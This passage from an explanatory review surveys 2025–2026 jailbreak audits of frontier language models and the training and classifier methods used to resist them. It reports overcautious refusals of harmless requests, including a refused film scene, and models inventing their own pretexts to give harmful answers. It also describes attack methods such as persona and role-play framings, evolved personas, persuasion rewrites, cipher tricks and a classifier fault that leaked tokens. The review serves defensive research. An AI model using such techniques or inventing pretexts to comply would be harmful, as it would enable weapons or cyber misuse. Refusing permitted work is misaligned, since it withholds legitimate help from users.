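| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also found none on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the two companies' previous flagship models. If one model refuses, an attacker can try another, so FAR.AI argues that the weakest leading model matters most.

The jailbreaks accounted for nearly all of the harmful answers. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 did so for none.

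On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert left out techniques that seemed unlikely to work but did not tailor the set to any particular model. Both sets did best in the same domains, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones.

The audit does not show how much role play contributed. The expert chose personas for many of the attacks, but the published charts identify techniques only by number. Some of the 385 combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 may contain no fiction. FAR.AI offers the full version to governments, developers and established researchers.

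Filters explain part of the difference between models. Claude Fable 5's API blocked every plain request in all five domains before the model could answer, so the audit can't show whether the model would resist a persona without its filters. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked most plain requests about biology and cyberattacks but fewer than 3% of those about chemical weapons. The audit still found no universal jailbreak for chemical weapons in GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model's training or a later filter must have stopped the attacks.

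The two weaker models also resisted jailbreaks better where their filters blocked more requests. Both APIs blocked at least 80% of plain requests about biology, the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. In the other four domains, they blocked less than 10% of plain requests, except that Grok 4.5's API blocked 39% of those about chemical weapons.

### What no successes in 1,000 tries can show

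Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations does not mean that none exist. Suppose a fraction p of all the possible combinations would work on a model. The chance that n random draws miss every one of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 draws the limit is 0.3%, so if more than about three in every thousand combinations worked, the researchers would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one.

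FAR.AI's pool contains more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks in the pool. Still, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are clearly more resistant than Grok 4.5, against which 63 successes imply a success rate of 5% to 8% (95% Wilson interval).

The limit applies only to random draws from this pool. The expert's 500 combinations were not random, so adding them to the 1,000 would not justify a limit of 0.2%. The limit also doesn't cover techniques missing from the list, or an attacker who rewrites a story each time the model refuses. The early stages could also have eliminated a few good combinations by chance. A combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of succeeding on fewer than four of the first eight.

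### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also calculated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model, dividing the cost of random search by the number found. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, the average for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

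Because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, the researchers also estimated the cost of trying combinations one at a time until one worked. Excluding biology, this cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Cyberattacks were Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the average but the most expensive of the four by this method, possibly because it gives less weight to near-duplicates. The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

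For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. This figure relies on the rule of three. If at most 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker has to try at least 333 on average. A longer search that found nothing would therefore have raised the estimate. FAR.AI says in the announcement that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

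### How grader errors affect the counts

In FAR.AI's audit, three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an answer had to satisfy all three to count as a successful jailbreak. Team members labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders, which had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

With that many misses, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. Let x be the share of requests on which an attack really succeeds. If the graders' errors are spread evenly, the measured success rate is

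0.764x + 0.023(1 − x)

which reaches 75% only when x is about 98%. An attack that really worked on nine requests in ten would therefore probably not count as universal. The true numbers for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are likely to be higher than those in the table.

The problem is worst in biology, where the graders missed a third of successes. An attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would get credit for about 48 on average, short of the 54 it needed to pass. Ten of the expert's combinations still passed on the older Grok 4.3, perhaps because thorough answers are easier to recognise. But grader errors could partly explain the lack of universal biology jailbreaks on the two weaker models.

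The findings of no successful jailbreaks for Claude and GPT are more reliable, because human labellers checked 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found none after a second review. They did not repeat this check on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The labellers were not weapons experts, and nobody tested whether the harmful answers were accurate, though Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks impair more capable models less.

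### Fixed templates and adaptive attacks

The FAR.AI attacks were all static. Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared static and adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and tested Claude Fable 5.1 some months later. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from malware and child safety to insults, misinformation and copyright. An answer counted as a successful attack if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

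| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates, including a DAN-style persona | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion, written once for each request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Search through many rewritten versions | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The repeated-rewriting attack covered only some of the requests, so its figures are less comparable with the others. The fixed templates succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 times in as many attempts on Claude Fable 5. Franco reports the six templates together, with 7,826 attempts each. Even if the DAN persona had produced every success, its rate would have been only 1.0% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Claude Fable 5. The DAN approach of 2022 is therefore close to useless on these two models, at least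 when an attacker uses it alone and unaltered.

Role play may still work when someone adapts it to the request. In the persuasion attack, an uncensored model rewrote each request using role play, hypothetical situations, appeals to authority and similar strategies. With one attempt and no feedback, the attack succeeded more than ten times as often as the templates on both models. This fits Ntais's finding that the way a story is written matters a great deal. Franco again gives no separate figure for role play.

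Persuasion also separated the Claude models most clearly, succeeding about 18 times as often on Claude Fable 5.1 as on Claude Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model for Claude Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. But the increase under search was much smaller, and success on child-safety requests fell by almost half, which suggests that a stronger attacker was not the whole explanation. A newer version of a model can therefore be easier to persuade, and Claude Fable 5's good results in July may not hold for Claude Fable 5.1 or 5.2.

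Some of the persuasion successes may have been acceptable fiction. Judges rated Claude Fable 5.1's answers harmful for 28% of requests in the violence and gore category, and Franco gives a novelist's violent scene as an example of the kind of framing the model accepted. But in about a fifth of the confirmed successes on this model, it began by refusing or warning and then gave the requested content anyway.

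Claude Fable 5 also replied less often, answering only 56% of the persuasion and search attempts, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only attempts that got an answer, search succeeded about equally often on the two models, at 9.7% and 10.1% respectively. Franco concludes that much of Claude Fable 5's advantage under search comes from declining to engage. That matters for understanding the model, but an empty reply protects the public just as well as a written refusal. The two models may also have answered different attempts, so their success rates are not quite comparable.

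### How the two studies fit together

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, meaning no single fixed attack that worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain. Franco's attacks produced 620 harmful answers from the same model. The two results are compatible because Franco counted individual successes, most of them from attacks rewritten for one request. Searching through rewritten versions worked on 5% of requests, far below FAR.AI's threshold, but an attacker who tries many requests will still get some harmful answers.

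The studies also tested different kinds of requests. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where it says developers have concentrated their safeguards. In Franco's study, search succeeded against Claude Fable 5 on 0.6% of cybersecurity requests and 8.2% of requests in the category that includes hate speech and harassment.

All three models in Franco's study came from Anthropic, so the failure of the fixed templates is not strong evidence for Franco's broader conclusion that disguising a request is no longer a viable attack on leading models. FAR.AI's attacks were also fixed in advance, and hundreds of them worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These attacks were stronger because they combined several techniques, while Franco's study used each template on its own. But the same combinations failed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the developer's safeguards must account for much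 of the difference in results.

### Audits that report role play separately

Cisco, which sells AI security products, published one of the few breakdowns of attack success rates by strategy. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could respond to the model. Role play and persona adoption had the highest success rate of five strategies, at 29.89%. Crescendo, in which the attacker escalates gradually from harmless questions, had the lowest, at 20.04%.

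This suggests that role play is still among the more effective strategies for an attacker who can adapt. But the ten-point range between strategies is much smaller than the range between models. Within every strategy, attack success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. The 30% average is therefore a poor predictor of how well role play would work on any particular model.

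Across all strategies, the attacks succeeded 88% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and 43% with it on. The rate was 73% on Gemini 3 Pro and 11% to 16% on five Claude models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, at 8%, although it was much easier to jailbreak with a single message. GPT-5.4, by contrast, was more vulnerable to conversations (25%) than to single messages (3%).

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a company might add, so Cisco's figures don't describe finished products. They deliberately included difficult prompts, and the prompts cover profanity and branded content as well as violence. They also compared the strategies only with each other, not with plain requests.

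In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the exercise, so it mostly measured the models' training. OpenAI (2025) reports asking Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and four of its own models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations.

DAN and developer-mode prompts had largely stopped working on the two Claude models. Instructions that gave them an evil system prompt, which is close to evil-alignment framing, occasionally worked, as did various encodings. The most effective method was to ask about a harmful act as a historical question. This requires no character or plot, so it can still work on a model that has learned to resist villain role-play.

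OpenAI's o3 resisted the historical framing more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. Overall, o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, but after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors explained most of this gap. The grader tended to mark an answer as a failure when the model steered the request towards something harmless without bluntly refusing. This error may be especially common with fictional prompts, since a model can continue a story and still leave out the dangerous part.

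*AI 세이프가드* (정 [Jeong], 2026), a South Korean newspaper article about FAR.AI, describes a model that refused a request about attacking infrastructure but began to help after the user added a short instruction to answer as an actor playing a part. This is only one example, but it shows that simple role play alone still worked on at least one model as of September 2026.

### Newer models and open weights

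The models FAR.AI tested in July already have successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt elicits help with a chemical or biological weapon. This figure combines single-message and multi-message attacks.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
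| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker seeking help with a chemical weapon would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon, if the attempts were independent. In practice they are not, because an attacker learns from failures and a company may suspend the account. One success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, since building a weapon takes many correct answers.

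Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break anonymised models. Of these attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and only about a quarter of participants had any success. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Neither the contest total nor the weapons figures separate role play from other methods.

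Safeguards around a model, such as classifiers, can hide a weakness in the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused every request, so a test of the product alone would have missed the problem.

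Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters, so its safety depends more on its training. In May 2026, FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reported success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain it tested, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged, which shows that developers do not always patch even well-known prompts.

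Open-weight models vary too. In July, the vendor F5 Labs (2026) gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a security score of 46.58, between Claude Sonnet 5 (93.08) and the closed Grok 4.3 (16.25). In August, F5 Labs ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI's ranking.

A determined expert can still break a highly ranked model. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had broken every leading system it examined, although doing so had become much harder.

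Audit results can also go out of date even when no new model is released. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' scores were stable between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to about 57%.

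## Training models to refuse inside a story

Companies' audit results differ partly because of their filters, and much of the remaining difference comes from training. Developers have tried several ways to teach a model that a story or persona does not change what it may reveal.

### Adding known framings to the refusal data

The simplest method is to collect jailbreaks, pair each one with a refusal and fine-tune the model on the pairs. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a large effort of this kind. Working partly by hand and partly with GPT-4, the researchers extracted tactics from jailbreaks that real users had written. They used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 synthetic prompts that includes both plain harmful requests and disguised ones.

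Such a training set covers only the tactics it includes. If it contains hundreds of amoral AI characters and few screenplays, a model trained on it may refuse DAN and still finish the poisoner's speech. The model can also overgeneralize, as Claude v1.3 apparently did in 2023 when it refused harmless questions inside role-play prompts. In both cases, the model has learned what the training prompts look like, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is dangerous.

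Refusal data also goes out of date. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that when a company changes its rules, training on old examples still teaches a model the old rules. Sample answers written by an older model can also make a newer model worse at unrelated tasks.

### Giving the same answer with and without the story

Irpan and colleagues' alternative, called consistency training, uses the model's own refusals, so nobody has to write them. They record the model's answer to a harmful request that it already refuses. They then wrap the request in a jailbreak, such as a role-play prompt, and train the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped version. They tested this on four of Google's open-weight Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried making the model's internal activations match across the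 two versions, but matching the answers reduced jailbreaks more.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained on recorded answers still tend to memorise the surface of the examples. In their version, the model writes a new answer to the wrapped request at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer. The score for a token is

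log P(token | wrapped request) − log P(token | plain request)

where the first probability comes from the model in training and the second from the frozen copy. Training pushes the average score down. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a word that starts the forbidden scene, and the copy gives the same word 0.005. The score is log 100, or about 4.6, so the model becomes less likely to write that word. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero and nothing changes.

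The researchers trained three small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. They also trained a separate attacker against each finished model, which is a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts. Models trained with the new method resisted about 99% of these attacks. The paper gives conflicting results for training on recorded answers. According to the abstract, models trained that way resisted 87% of attacks, but according to the introduction, 87% of attacks succeeded. The new method's advantage is therefore either about 12 or about 86 percentage points.

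One example from Han and colleagues shows a drawback. A user asks for a film scene in which a con artist tricks a victim over the phone. The model trained on recorded answers writes the scene. The model trained with the new method refuses and suggests making a more positive film, which they present as the correct result. A fraudster could use a convincing script, but plenty of legitimate films contain such a scene, and a screenwriter might reasonably call the refusal a mistake. Consistency training teaches the model to treat the story as irrelevant, so the model cannot weigh these considerations. Ignoring the story is appropriate when the user wants a real poison and its dose, but not when they only want a scene set at a frightening dinner party.

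### Training against evolving personas

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, apply the idea to personas and add an opponent that searches for better ones. They assume that a persona may change how a model speaks but should not change whether its answer is safe. For any persona p and harmful request q, they want

P(safe answer | p, q) ≈ P(safe answer | q)

The attacking side evolves personas much as Zhang and colleagues did. A large model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites and merges character descriptions, and the system favours those that most often get harmful answers from the target. It also raises a persona's score when personas derived from it succeed, so that promising lines are not dropped too early. On the StrongREJECT requests, the best personas raised the share of harmful answers from 1.6% to 93.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.0% to 63.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small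 open-weight models.

The defending side trains the target on 100 varied personas from this search. It minimises the sum

L = L(preference) + 0.1 × L(examples) + L(invariance)

The preference term trains the model to favour safe answers over harmful ones, using 20,000 pairs, half of them from persona attacks. The examples term uses 15,000 ordinary instructions and harmless requests to preserve the model's general abilities and discourage needless refusals. Qwen3-Max rewrote the answers to a third of these in the voice of a random persona, so that the model would not learn to treat every persona as an attack.

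The invariance term measures how far a persona changes the model's answer to a harmful request. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

Σ P(y | q) × log [P(y | q) / P(y | p, q)]

The sum runs over the possible outputs y. Suppose there are only two, refusing and complying, and the model refuses a plain request 98% of the time but only 10% of the time when it plays a villain. The divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. If the villain refuses 95% of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.01. Training keeps the model's answer to the plain request fixed as the target, because otherwise the model could minimize this term by becoming equally harmful with and without the persona.

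For the main test, the researchers used new personas based on personality types and evolved with a different search method. The table gives the average attack success rate on seven sets of harmful requests and the average refusal rate on five sets of harmless requests.

| Training | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless requests refused |
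|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Preference and examples terms only | 9.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| All three terms | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

The full method makes persona attacks much less effective on both models. More than 90% of the improvement remains without the invariance term, which suggests that most of it comes from the training data. Adding the invariance term to the other two still makes both models give fewer harmful answers and refuse slightly fewer harmless requests.

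Ordinary role-play seems to have become only slightly worse. On CharacterEval, a Chinese test of role-playing, Qwen's score for staying in character fell from 2.833 to 2.823, and its score for being an engaging character did not change. Llama's scores fell slightly more, from 2.692 to 2.632 for staying in character and from 2.860 to 2.815 for being engaging. Li and colleagues give no separate results for villains or dark fiction, which this training seems most likely to harm.

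The test personas were new to the trained models, but the researchers had evolved them against Qwen3-Max. An attacker who could develop personas against the finished model might succeed more often. The training also protects only partly against other framings. On disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, with no added persona, the trained Qwen gave harmful answers 24.2% of the time, down from 45.8%.

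Other researchers try to strengthen the model's own character. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a safety-minded role into the model, so that role-playing becomes part of the defence. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to have a particular character and then gave it harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original model answered 8.1% of them harmfully, while none of the three versions with a trained character did so for more than 1.4%. But in a separate test of the models acting as agents, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions more often than the original, in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples compared with 2.4%.

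### Ranking the developer's rules above the persona

Many persona prompts make a claim about authority, such as that the character doesn't have to follow the developer's rules. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argues that such attacks work partly because models often give a user's text the same weight as the developer's. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to ignore lower-ranking instructions when they conflict with higher-ranking ones, and reported that the model became more robust even to types of attack absent from the training data.

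The full ranking puts the output of tools, such as web searches, below system, developer and user messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely, as a procedure that narrows down the set of all possible replies. The procedure goes down the ranking and at each level keeps only the replies that also satisfy that level's instructions. If no reply would be left, it ignores that level's conflicting instructions and keeps the set as it was.

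Suppose the system message forbids usable instructions for poisoning, and a novelist asks the model to write as a bitter aunt who is contemplating murder. Many replies satisfy both, so the model should play the aunt. If the novelist adds that the aunt ignores all rules and must state a real dose, no reply can satisfy both the system message and the full request. The model should then ignore the demand for a dose. Read literally, the definition leaves open whether the model should also ignore the rest of the novelist's request, and a model that did so would refuse the whole scene.

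Guo and colleagues trained this behaviour on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering only "yes" or "no". An attacking model writes messages to get the model being trained to break the rule, and revises them based on the results. The researchers left out jailbreaks for harmful content because no simple program can grade those reliably, so any improvement on harmful requests has to carry over from the simple tasks.

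The gains from training carried over to difficult conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, where unsafe answers from GPT-5-Mini fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with a written safety policy in the system prompt. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on the training tasks, with bonuses for success. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, although they made more attempts on the trained one. Training slightly reduced the model's general quality, and its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

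Some training tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing these counted as a failure. When the researchers removed these tasks, the model became slightly safer, but its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Without such examples, a model can easily score well in training by refusing anything suspicious.

Ranking instructions helps less against a story that makes no claim to authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of the hierarchy when it leads to behaviour that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. A thriller whose plot needs a real poison does not override any instruction by itself, so the model must first recognise that finishing the scene would break a rule. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes three ways a reasoning model can fail: it may miss the relevant instruction, rank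 the instructions incorrectly, or reason correctly but still write a reply that breaks the rule.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 (the safety report published with the model) explicitly describes such a chain of command for ranking instructions. The same paper warns that a model can still give the user's request too much weight internally. In FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard, Timm and colleagues go further than ranking and recommend that user instructions should not be able to redefine the model's role, suppress refusals or authorise restricted content. Taken literally, the part about roles would also rule out ordinary role-play, so a developer would need to let users change the character's voice but not its limits.

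### Reasoning over written rules

A model trained only on examples has to infer the rules from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trains a model to reason and be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives this model conversations with the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, so the model refers to the rules as it reasons about its answer. A second model, also given the rules, filters out poor results.

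OpenAI next deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining conversations, including the reasoning. This teaches the model to recall the rules without seeing them. The final stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The second model scores the first model's answers against the rules. The process doesn't need people to write or label the answers.

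In OpenAI's published example, a user hides a request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it and considers the policy. It then refuses. The same steps would suit a fictional request. A model that recalls a rule against actionable instructions in any context could detect them in a character's speech, even if its training included no stories of that kind.

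OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and handled harmless requests better. That comparison does not isolate the method's effect, because the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's summary gives no separate result for fiction.

### When a model invents its own pretext

Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that models can also reason their way to a harmful answer without any jailbreak from the user. They studied open-weight models that other developers had trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the StrongREJECT requests, and afterward they did so for 60% to 95%. These rates are high partly because an answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail or some vague guidance.

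In a substantial share of these cases, the model's written reasoning contained an excuse for complying that nothing in the prompt supported, such as that the user was a security professional or a student, that the question was hypothetical, or that the answer was for a story. In more than 85% of the cases with such an excuse, the reasoning had correctly identified the request as harmful. The researchers checked the training data for one family of models, s1.1, and did not find common phrases of this kind, such as "fiction" or "hypothetical".

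To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers stopped one model whenever it wrote an excuse and made it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They then compared how the original and rewritten sentences changed the model's activations. The excuses raised a measure of willingness to comply by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. Fictional excuses had about the same effect as the others. This is good evidence that a made-up context changes how the model represents a request, even when the model invents that context itself.

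The researchers retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on its original 1,000 reasoning problems plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety policies. The share of StrongREJECT requests that it answered harmfully fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and its scores on science and mathematics tests did not drop. Excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of its safe answers, but the model no longer acted on them.

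The protection was weaker when users supplied the pretext. The retrained model still gave harmful answers to 19.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, down from 90.7% before retraining. More examples of the same kind would probably not solve this, since a Llama model retrained with the 50 examples failed on 24.6% of these requests and one trained with the full set of 1,000 failed on 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety-reasoning data needs to include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

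### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these methods can still leave a model with only two choices, to comply or to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. Its older models had learned to judge requests by their apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused a slightly more malicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. A jailbreak writer can exploit this by changing the apparent intent, for example with a story.

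OpenAI's newer policy asks whether the answer itself would make harmful action materially easier. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, graders then score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and the model receives the reward

r = h × s

An answer can score well for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. For example, a novelist might ask for a dinner-party murder scene that includes a real poison and dose.

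| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene with the poison and dose | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The scene with the poison left unnamed | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The best reply is the one most novelists could use. It does not matter whether the user is really a novelist, because the third reply would be of little help to a poisoner. The method therefore suits fiction better than training that aims for the same refusal with or without a story.

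Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and the two models were about equally safe when the intent was plainly good or bad. The new model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers argue that its extra failures were less severe. On 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal activity, outside reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%.

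GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Other developers seem to be moving in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a preference for more helpful answers that still comply with policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which aims to keep refusals but make them more constructive, describes a growing body of research on safe and informative replies.

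The study has no separate results for fiction. GPT-5's strong resistance to stories in the MMJailBench comparison is encouraging, but this method was only one part of its training. The new policy also still depends partly on intent, because the model should refuse even general information if a user clearly expresses a wish to cause harm. Characters in thrillers often express such wishes, so the model still has to work out whether a character is speaking for the user.

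The method also depends on how accurately the grader scores safety. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison suggested that some graders may overlook harmful content inside a story. If the safety grader had that weakness, training would reward a model for having a character state the dose.

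## Classifiers and monitors around the model

A chat model is trained both to write stories and to keep dangerous detail out of them. A company can use a safeguard classifier for the second task. This is a separate model or probe that screens the user's message, the model's reasoning or its answer, and can block any of them.

A separate classifier helps against fictional jailbreaks because it takes no part in the story. Developers train it only to label text, so it can check a finished scene for usable instructions and ignore the plot. It should let a thriller's poisoning scene through unless the scene names a real poison and its dose.

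However, most classifiers are also language models, and Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of graders suggested that a story may mislead them too, in which case the filter would let the dose through.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of such a system. The system starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits content on the properties of household chemicals and forbids content on purifying restricted ones. This constitution is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes Claude's character.

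A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category and answers to them. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and they add harmless material so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like. They then fine-tune language models on the labelled examples.

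With this method, a company can change what it blocks by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It later rewrote the rules to describe in detail which harmless uses were exempt. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of redirected biology requests by about 85%.

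The 2025 system had two classifiers. One screened the prompt and was trained partly on prompts that tried to set up a code for the answer. The other screened the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate exceeded a threshold. A reader might get most of the dinner party scene before it stops where the woman begins to explain her method.

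Once the system has cut an answer off, nothing later in the text can reverse the decision. Towards the end of training, the researchers therefore score the classifier on its highest estimate so far:

p = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

where s₁ to sₜ are its estimates after each token. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates for four tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.05. The answer stops at the third token, even though the fourth looks harmless. Scoring the classifier this way teaches it to raise its estimate only when it has good evidence.

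### The 2025 tests and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. They used role play and DAN-style templates, among many other methods. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave.

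The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is little evidence of how a filter usable in practice would perform. In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grader instead of the filter. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through length alone. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which is about a paragraph and much more than is needed to state a dose.

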